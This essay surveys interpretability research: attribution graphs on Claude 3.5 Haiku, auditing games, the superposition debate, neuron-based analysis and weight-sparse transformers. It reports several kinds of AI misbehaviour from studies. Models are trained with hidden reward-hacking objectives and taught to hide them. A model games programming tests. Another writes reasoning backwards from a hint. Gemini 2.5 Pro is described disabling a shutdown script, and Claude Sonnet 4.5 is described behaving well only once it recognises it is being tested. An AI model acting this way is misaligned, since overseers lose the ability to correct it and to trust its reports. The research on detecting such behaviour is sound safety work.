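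The corrected stand-in gives exactly the same output as the model on the prompt being studied, but only because the researchers added back whatever was missing. Without the corrections, their best transcoder chose the same next token as a small 18-layer model on half of the test prompts. When the researchers disturbed features in both the corrected stand-in and the model, the two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew from layer to layer. A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, which is why step 5 is essential.

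### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time, using a transcoder with 30 million features. In one example, given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas.

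The graph suggests that it does both. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that push the model to name a capital. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate features for saying "Austin". There are also connections from Dallas to Austin that skip Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested this on the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it stopped naming capitals. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". They had found and replaced a step, Texas, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

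Circuit tracing is much faster than the work on Chinchilla. Lindsey and colleagues say that when a graph works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, though testing it can take longer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the release of software that lets others make graphs for models with public weights.

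But the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their published examples are successes and a biased sample, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention is the biggest gap. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model located it. An induction head does that, and researchers could already explain this step with older methods. Graphs for multiple-choice questions have the same gap. The graph leads back to a feature that is active at the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified that option. Working by hand, Lieberum and colleagues had at least found some of the heads involved.

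The error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. When someone asked for malware in scrambled letters, Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why. The graphs also normally omit features that stayed inactive, even when their inactivity explains the answer. And many features are narrower than their labels suggest. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all twelve, but found none.

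Even good features are easy to mislabel. Researchers can check an arithmetic feature on every possible sum, and when they did, they found numerous mistakes in the labels they had given after reading examples. They had labeled one feature as "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They wondered how much worse their labels must be for features related to refusing requests, which they can't check this way.

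A partial picture can still reveal something that a model's own explanation hides. In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a calculation involving the cosine of 23,423, a value it can't work out, and told it the answer they had got by hand. Haiku wrote out steps that led to the same answer. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to choose a value for the cosine. When the researchers changed the hint, the reasoning changed to match. This was easier than a real investigation because they already had a clear idea of what they might find.

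Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very likely miss the important computation in a safety check, so a search that finds no problem should only slightly reduce suspicion that a model is dangerous.

### A model with a secret objective

Anthropic researchers had already tried a more realistic investigation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed such flaws, including giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers trained the model to exploit some of the listed flaws, and it began exploiting others without direct training, which suggests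 that it had learned a general objective and not just a set of habits. They also penalised it for mentioning the flaws, so it did not reveal its objective when asked.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had planted, and that three of them found the objective. The exercise shows that people can uncover a hidden objective, but it is less clear that they needed the model's internals to do it. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which looks for passages by their meaning, turned out to be a good baseline. He took this to show that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than his team had realised.

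Lindsey and colleagues later made attribution graphs for the same model. They found a feature for the fictional study's flaws and gave the model 100 short messages in the format of a conversation with an assistant. The feature was active for all 100 messages, but for only one when they removed that format. The model apparently represented the flaws whenever it played the assistant, whatever the topic. Suppressing this and several related features reduced the chance that the model would begin an extra verse from about 48% to 12%. For chocolate, however, most of the effect came through separate connections, so that habit had become partly independent of the objective.

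These are some of the best results from circuit tracing, and they suggest that auditors should look for features that are active in every conversation. But Lindsey and colleagues already knew what Marks's team had planted. Recognising a feature for a fictional study is much easier if you know that the study is in the training data.

### Do auditors do better with internals?

By 2026, researchers were running such contests on dozens or hundreds of models, with AI agents as the investigators. This let researchers compare white-box tools, which read or change a model's internals, with black-box tools, which use only its inputs and outputs.

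Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could talk to each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

With conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, a black-box one, raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. White-box tools helped with some models, but none matched the best black-box tools, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's activations towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3%. With this tool, models often admitted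 to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads.

Sparse autoencoders did help in a few cases, which the averages obscure. In one group of models that were sceptical of proposals to regulate AI, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation and in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which showed it features related to AI governance. With the black-box tool, it found the behaviour in 15. In other cases the autoencoder produced a good clue that the agent failed to use. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

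Black-box methods have an obvious advantage if a model gives itself away when it talks. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a strong correlation of 0.79 between how often a model mentions its planted bias while reasoning and how often a black-box audit finds it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, therefore controlled what the models say about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to rules that depended on between one and four of ten listed facts. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the rest. It predicted this percentage of them correctly:

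| Information besides the ten decisions | Honest explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |

Asking the models worked best when they were honest. When they weren't, the agent did better with internals, but not with the features and circuits that researchers had spent so much time on. Gradients are the basis of the simplest saliency maps, and relevance patching is a newer method for finding circuits.

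Zhong and colleagues also examined why the tools differed. Gradients and relevance patching gave higher scores to the facts that the decision depended on, while the autoencoders' scores picked out those facts no better than chance. An autoencoder might correctly show that the model represents a car's colour, but the auditor needs to know whether the colour affects the decision. This is the old difference between a probe and a causal intervention, and identifying more features won't remove it.

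Nobody knows how well any of these results apply to behaviour that developers didn't plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises this doubt about auditing games in general, because researchers plant the behaviour through narrow training and the results can vary a lot with how they do that training. Sheshadri and colleagues think planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge during ordinary training. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on simple planted rules are unlikely to succeed on harder problems. But an autoencoder that is bad at revealing a rule about car purchases could still be good at revealing a general motive.

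Black-box tools have no clear lead in the cases that matter most either. The hardest models in *AuditBench* learned their behaviour from example conversations, then went through the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing it. On those models, no black-box or white-box tool raised the agent's success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most lowered it.

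## Did the theory of superposition send the field the wrong way?

Researchers built sparse autoencoders because they had come to think that a network's neurons were the wrong thing to study. Their main reason was superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped find the first evidence for superposition, wrote that he and his colleagues had misread that evidence. If he is right, the field spent several years trying to separate features that never overlapped much.

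### Cats, cars and dogs

The evidence came from InceptionV1, the image network with the curve detectors. In *Zoom In*, Chris Olah, Cammarata and their colleagues showed a neuron that responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that it was detecting something the two have in common, because the images they generated to excite it showed a cat's eyes and whiskers and the shiny front of a car, but no subtle shared feature.

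They also had a circuit that seemed to explain how such neurons arise. One layer had a neuron for cars, which fed into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. Olah and Cammarata, who had found the circuit in 2019, concluded that the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it.

Some invented numbers show how that could work. Suppose there are four dog neurons, and each breed of dog gives one of them an activation of 1, while a car gives all four an activation of 0.5. A later neuron could then compute

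car = max(0, d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ − 1)

which is 1 for a car and 0 for any single dog. The four neurons now store five things. The scheme fails when two breeds appear together, because the sum is again 2 and the later neuron reports a car. That hardly matters if such pictures are rare.

### Why sharing can pay

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) on networks small enough to draw. They made up the data, so they knew what the features were. Each input was a list x of features, and each feature was usually zero and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list into a shorter one, h, and then rebuild it:

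h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimised the squared difference between x and x̂, with a larger penalty for errors on features the researchers had marked as important. Each column of W is the vector that represents one feature in the network.

In one version, the network had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important ones at right angles and left out the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

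The version with four features is easy to check by hand. Put feature 1 to the right, feature 2 up, feature 3 to the left and feature 4 down, so that

h = (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄)

If only feature 1 is present, with a value of 0.8, then h is (0.8, 0) and the network rebuilds the list perfectly, because ReLU turns the −0.8 for feature 3 into zero. Features 1 and 2 can also occur together without interfering. But if feature 1 is 0.8 and feature 3 is 0.5, they partly cancel, and the network outputs 0.3 for feature 1 and zero for feature 3.

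Whether this is worth it depends on how often such collisions happen. Let p be the chance that a feature is present, and suppose all the features are independent and equally important. Take one pair, such as features 1 and 3. The network could give feature 1 the whole dimension and always guess the average value, p/2, for feature 3. Or it could let them share. The average squared errors are

dropping feature 3: p/3 − p²/4

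sharing: p²/3

The first is the variance of the dropped feature. The second contains p² because sharing causes errors only when both features are present. Each output is then wrong by the smaller of the two values, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average.

| How often each feature is present | Error from dropping one | Error from sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 57% of the time (4/7) | 0.109 | 0.109 |
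| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Below 4/7, sharing is better, and for rare features it is much better.

In this example, feature 1 could instead have shared a dimension with feature 2 or feature 4, with exactly the same error. This makes neurons harder to interpret, because the features that share a neuron may be unrelated.

Nobody disputes these results, but they come from data that the researchers designed. They show that networks can save room by overlapping sparse features, without showing that InceptionV1 did so or that the things people recognise in photographs behave like independent random numbers.

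### From neurons to dictionaries

Cammarata describes two ways of doing interpretability. Researchers can study a network's neurons directly, watching how data flows through them and testing explanations by experiment, or they can assume there is a list of features to find and train a second model to extract them. He thinks the field began with the first approach and fell back on the second because researchers thought they had to untangle networks before they could study them.

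Observations as well as theory led to the change. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues had a person score neurons from their one-layer language model for interpretability, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used a language model to describe neurons automatically, and by its most generous measure about 1.7% of them were interpretable.

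You would expect these scores if networks overlap their features, but also if the features simply don't line up with neurons or if the tools for describing neurons are bad. *Toy Models of Superposition* gave its readers a precise mechanism for the first explanation, and they had nothing comparable for the others. Some researchers, including Arora and colleagues, continued to study neurons anyway.

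### The same neurons, read again

Cammarata, who now works at the company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He calls the essay an informal "working hypothesis".

He first takes back his interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In* had ruled out this kind of shared feature.

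He also retracts the claim that a circuit spread a car over dog neurons. If the network had stored the car there, some later neuron should have recovered it, like the one in the example that adds up four activations and subtracts 1. Cammarata writes that "nothing reads that combination", and he now sees the connections as ordinary generalisation. The team published no other circuit of this kind, he never saw another, and as far as he knows, nobody else has published one.

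This is a serious problem for the original claim. Olah and Cammarata had every weight in the network, so they could have looked for the later neuron in 2019. An observation that only partly fit the hypothesis became its standard illustration, and other people then built on it.

The other reason for pessimism was that the researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata blames the network's design, which made its later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made the result look worse than it was. Engineers have since changed network designs to help deep layers learn. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with such changes, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer are now easily interpretable.

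Because the network's size and data stayed the same, having too few neurons for the things in the pictures can't fully explain why the original was hard to interpret. It could still be part of the explanation, since a badly designed network may waste many of its neurons. "Easily interpretable" is also a judgement, and it can depend a great deal on who makes it and on how weak an activation they try to explain.

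Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from training versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. One neuron detected many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. On the superposition account, neurons in smaller networks should instead combine more unrelated things.

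Elhage and colleagues had seen something similar in a variation of their experiment. When they made features occur together and gave the network too little room, it sometimes stored the features' combination and dropped the differences between them. So their mathematics allows for what Cammarata describes. The outcome depends on how features occur together in the data, and a toy experiment can't show how they occur together in photographs.

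### Growing from "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata replaces superposition with what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron grows offshoots during training, as a branch grows smaller branches. In his example, a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the trained neuron might think it detected two unrelated things. He also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and tracked the neurons he found hardest to interpret. They too were expanding to detect things related to what they already detected.

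This is risky because people can connect almost anything with enough intermediate steps. One of the careful researchers who saw no relation between cats and cars in 2020 now sees one. The random directions in the BERT study showed how easily people find such connections.

Watching a neuron develop during training is better evidence than inventing a connection afterwards, because the order of events can disprove the explanation. If the neuron had responded to "do it yourself" before it responded to "diy", the explanation would be wrong. Researchers could also mix examples from two unrelated neurons and show the mixtures to the same judges, without telling them which sets were real. If the judges call most of the mixtures related as well, their verdict on the real neurons is weak evidence.

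### How many jobs does a neuron have?

For language models, Cammarata counts something slightly different from neurons. In many current models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers:

a = SiLU(gate) × up

Here "gate" and "up" are two weighted sums of the layer's inputs, and SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU. Since "up" can be negative, the activation a can be too. The neuron adds a × w, where w is a fixed list of numbers, to the running list for that position in the text. A positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts a multiple, so the neuron can push the model in two opposite directions, which Cammarata calls its poles.

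In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7% have two related jobs. They don't yet understand the other 2–4%. They report similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

Because the audit counts poles, it can't rule out a simple kind of superposition. In the toy example with four features in two dimensions, features 1 and 3 sit at opposite ends of one axis, and features 2 and 4 sit at opposite ends of the other. Each pole represents only one feature, so an audit of poles would find nothing wrong, even though the network stores twice as many features as it has dimensions. The audit is better evidence against worse kinds of superposition, in which one end of a neuron helps store many unrelated features.

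The percentages also depend on how strong an activation must be to count. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, and researchers have to decide whether those are separate jobs. One tool wrongly listed unrelated jobs for this neuron because it looked only at earlier words, when the neuron was often responding to the fact that "boat" was about to come next. If Cammarata counts only strong activations, his figure for neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures is about 97%, though his samples are small. He doesn't think a single score is very important and included one partly because early reviewers wanted a number.

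### Switching off the weak activations

On 10 November, Goodfire published measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). This mixture-of-experts model divides the neurons in each layer into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. Cammarata is a co-author, so the paper isn't an independent check of his essay.

They first asked how many neurons the model needs. For each token, they kept the 7.8% of expert neurons with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

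Next, they looked at why a neuron fires. They traced which earlier parts of the model drove each strong activation and which later parts used it, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This method partly avoids having to decide whether two texts are related, because a neuron that does the same calculation for the same later parts counts as doing one thing, however different the texts look.

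Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- Another model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model used the description to imitate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the imitation in place of the deleted neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the researchers thought such a repair could undo.
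- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the model is wrong 5% of the time both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. Given 1,000 ordinary passages, the model would probably find the one where the neuron fires, but it would also flag about 50 others. The other two tests are harder to pass with a vague description. To write text that sets a new record for the neuron's activation, you need to know what the neuron responds to most.

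The BERT study is a reason to ask whether random directions would have done as well, and Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of modes. Even without those baselines, random directions would be unlikely to reproduce the result about weak activations. A random direction mixes thousands of neurons, so the values along it roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% of values on a bell curve account for only about 38% of the total squared activity. Removing the remaining values, which account for the other 62%, would probably do much more damage than Tigges and colleagues saw.

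But all of their figures for this test come from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the test on 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, which doesn't use experts, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The other three families without experts showed the same trend.

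So neurons are much less sparse in these models than in the one Goodfire chose. As models grow, the share of neurons needed per token falls, but the number rises. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 20 times as many per token as the smallest. A researcher who wants to follow one prediction therefore has more neurons to read in a larger model, even if each one is perfectly clear.

### One neuron, two Johns

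On 23 November, two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reported a study of what a neuron adds to the model's output (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*). Most earlier work had asked what makes a neuron fire. To read the lists of numbers that neurons add, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way to read off the concepts a model represents partway through its layers.

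One neuron in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters fires for a question about a password-cracking tool and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards saying "John". It looks like a textbook polysemantic neuron if we consider only the topics of the questions, and an automatic description of when it fires doesn't mention the name.

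Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contribute two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model, which makes it easier to follow a computation from layer to layer. Facts are still spread out, so making the model get one wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons mostly represent things related to the fact.

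The 1% and the older scores for neurons don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. A neuron can respond to very different texts and still have one effect on the output. Researchers who judged neurons by their inputs measured a real property, but they took it to mean that neurons responding to varied texts had no single purpose.

You could also doubt that "John" is one concept. A hacker's tool and an evangelist share only a name, and a researcher looking for the model's idea of the evangelist won't find it in this neuron. The neuron is mixed if features are things in the world, but clean if they are steps in the model's computation. No amount of data about this neuron will settle which definition to use, because people can agree about everything it does and still define features differently.

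If the theory of superposition had sent researchers to the wrong units, we might expect the right ones to work better in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report mixed results for neurons. Neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, which also beat sparse autoencoders. Neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and they help an auditor find hidden behaviour in fine-tuned models. Because neurons need no extra training, they are attractive even when they only match trained methods.

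### What readable neurons leave unexplained

Many people took Cammarata's essay to mean much more than this. In *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, Landymore (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". One commenter joked that even Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is famous for predicting that AI will kill everyone, would have to lower his estimate of that risk.

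Other researchers were unimpressed. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that people understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda also thinks the work stretches the word "readable" too far.

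The November studies partly answer the charge that Cammarata's view is a hunch, since they include experiments that could have contradicted it. Potts's other point is harder to answer. Every transistor in the chip that Jonas and Kording studied simply turned on and off, and the difficulty was in understanding how the transistors worked together.

Hilton's organisation has had the same trouble with its network of 432 parameters, although its researchers know what several of the neurons do. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons in its MLP layers. Even if Cammarata's audit is correct, the 2–4% of poles he doesn't understand would number between 65,000 and 130,000, not counting the attention heads.

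Cammarata accepts some of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he said that the news is not a full solution and that he doesn't know how much combinations of neurons matter. If much of a model's reasoning depends on combinations, researchers will again need a way to decide which ones to look at, and they may end up with something like the dictionaries he wants to do without.

Rare situations are a separate worry. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises Goodfire's work but points out that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations outside a model's training. A description that works on ordinary text may fail there, as the descriptions of BERT's neurons did when the researchers changed the dataset. A 2.9% rise in average loss is also weak evidence about rare cases, because the average would barely move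 if the weak activations mattered a great deal in one text out of 10,000.

### Was theory or observation at fault?

The observations came before the theory of superposition, so the theory did not cause the original mistake. Olah and Cammarata were doing what Nanda recommends, looking at a real network with few preconceptions and investigating what seemed odd. They correctly observed that a neuron responded to both cats and cars, but wrongly concluded that the two had nothing in common for the network because they could see nothing in common themselves. The Othello researchers made a similar mistake when they assumed that, for the network, a board has black and white pieces.

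Theory then made the mistake harder to notice. After 2022, people could explain any neuron they didn't understand by saying that it was in superposition, and elegant mathematics showed why a network would use superposition. Having an explanation for every failure didn't encourage anyone to try again. Bricken and colleagues might well have turned to dictionaries without the theory, since a rater couldn't interpret their median neuron. But the theory gave researchers a reason to think that better tools for reading neurons would be a waste of time.

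The theory also made it possible to find the error. Under superposition, networks store features in order to use them, so some later neuron must read the car back out of the dog neurons. The theory also predicts that neurons should become more mixed as a network gets smaller. Both predictions are about real networks, and Cammarata checked them. Those checks would not have ruled out a vaguer idea, such as that networks are messy.

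Nanda's rule about unchecked theory holds up here, provided that checking means more than finding an example. One circuit was enough evidence to justify studying superposition, but not enough to justify abandoning neurons because of it. It isn't clear that waiting for a better theory would have helped, because the missing information was about what training does to particular networks, which Cammarata found out by training them.

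His evidence on size comes from image networks, and it is the part most worth repeating with language models. Someone could train language models of very different sizes on the same text and have judges who don't know the sizes compare their neurons. If the neurons in small models cover broad but sensible topics, that would support Cammarata's account. If they instead combine unrelated topics, as one neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model did with Korean text and academic citations, superposition is still a plausible explanation for the models that people most want to understand.

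## How have research teams changed their bets?

Researchers still disagree about whether to study neurons, dictionary features or something else, but they have to choose projects anyway. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems it could solve with partial understanding. That same month, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the original goal. His team had begun training networks that are easier to reverse-engineer. A year later, Anthropic's team announced that it had moved in much the same direction as DeepMind's.

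### Problems first, methods second

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and six DeepMind colleagues ask researchers to start from a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help to make very advanced AI safe. Researchers can't work directly on AI that doesn't exist yet, so they next choose a proxy task, a problem on today's models with a measurable result. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had got closer to the North Star.

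Proxies can fail badly. If the goal is to catch a model that lies strategically, a detector that only notices open admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie that matters. Nanda's team therefore wants researchers to keep looking for ways they could succeed on their own proxy without achieving the goal.

The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, and probes. It took this approach to study Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model was solving maths problems one at a time and had been told in a message that the shutdown would come before it finished. It sometimes resisted even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its reasoning and saw that it was confused because it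 couldn't both finish the problems and comply. When they told it that the shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

They reached this explanation without needing to look at any activations. It may not fit other models, because the group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the extra instruction. Nanda and his co-authors say that this broader programme isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and that the name doesn't matter.

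### The model that noticed the test

Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. More realistic tests were hard to produce because the model could also recognise text written by a language model, which ruled out most of the easy ways to make them.

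Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead, using a method called steering. Researchers often build a steering vector by comparing two sets of texts, in this case some that suggest a test and some that don't:

v = average activation on texts that suggest a test − average activation on the other texts

They then run the model with each activation h replaced by

h′ = h − αv

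where α sets the strength of the change. Nanda and colleagues had made the same kind of edit when they added a "mine" or "yours" direction to Othello-GPT. With a vector for evaluation awareness subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour at a rate of roughly 8%.

The model may have been holding back behaviour that it would show outside a test. But the vector may also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it caused the misbehaviour. Nanda's team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers should check for it. They could subtract the same vector in conversations that the model has no reason to mistake for a test. If the model misbehaved more there too, the second explanation would become more likely.

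So the 8% is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, especially as the steering only partly removed its awareness of the tests. It was still useful to know that the 0% could not be trusted. In a talk the same week, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) stressed that simple steering had worked better than more complex methods. His team had expected sparse autoencoders to help steer an abstract concept like this one, but they did no better.

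### What remains of Nanda's 2023 case?

Nanda still distrusts ideas that nobody has checked, and he now applies that distrust to his own team's methods. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be or what people could do with a smaller one. The team learned far more from practical tests, such as the one in which a linear probe detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called boring but effective.

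His "bold hypothesis", that networks contain structure people can follow, has partly held up. Nanda and his co-authors now think that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also matter for performance. Researchers have made progress on the legible structure but little on the messier rules. Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours. The DeepMind post is a little less pessimistic, leaving open the possibility that more time and investment might still make it work.

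The argument that progress has been slow because few people work on mechanistic interpretability is now much weaker. Wiblin puts the field at hundreds of people, up from the few dozen Nanda counted in 2023.

Nanda has also become stricter about toy models. In 2023 he thought a two-layer transformer trained on ordinary text was promising to study. His team now holds work on toy models, and even on GPT-2 small, to a higher standard than work on leading models, because researchers can too easily spend their effort explaining quirks that won't generalise. The modular addition project might have had trouble meeting that standard at the start.

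### Forcing most weights to zero

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) still wants to understand neural networks fully, and thinks researchers have made plenty of progress towards simple and faithful circuits. One reason he wants this is that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to find out what is going on. He is thinking largely of debugging. A programmer who sees only a program's output may need many experiments to find a fault that would be obvious to someone watching each step. Similarly, a model that behaves well because it is honest may give the same answers as one that behaves well because it has recognised a test.

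Understanding every step is hard in an ordinary transformer because its parts have so many connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls these connections a "dense web". A neuron with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 weights, and any of them might matter. If training forces 99% of the weights to be zero, researchers have an average of only ten connections per neuron to explain.

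Gao and colleagues trained language models under a restriction of this kind in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). For each of a set of narrow tasks, they then pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task to a fixed standard. In one task, the model has to close a string with the right quotation mark, which takes only a few components. One neuron can respond to any quotation mark, and another can record whether it is single or double. An attention head can then use the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

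On these tasks, the sparse models' circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from dense models with comparable pretraining loss, according to a result quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI experiment finds that sparse models could give AI builders the tools*. Matching the losses matters because a model that predicts text badly might have small circuits just because it does less. Many of the circuits are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard, and they describe how the model does a whole task, whereas an attribution graph covers a single prompt.

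The researchers found that making the weights sparser makes a model easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve the trade-off, but in a summary of the work, Gao describes sparse models as extremely expensive to train and run, and considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train leading models this way.

Gao's team therefore also wants to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. It trains "bridges" that connect the two models' activations at each layer, so that people could study the sparse model as a replacement for the dense one. The results are preliminary, and the replacement has the same weakness as the transcoders in circuit tracing. If the sparse model reaches an answer in a different way, even a perfect explanation of it will be wrong about the dense model.

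The circuits may not even explain the sparse models they come from. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match what the full models compute. Pruning can cause this mismatch because it keeps a small set of parts that can do the task, whether or not the full model relies on them. A network can contain many such sets. The tiny XOR network had 85 circuits that could each do its task perfectly.

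A component's role in one narrow task may also be only part of what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore studied single weights and concluded that these weights appear interpretable (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, 2026). Sparse training gives researchers fewer connections to explain, but they still need a standard for judging whether an explanation is right.

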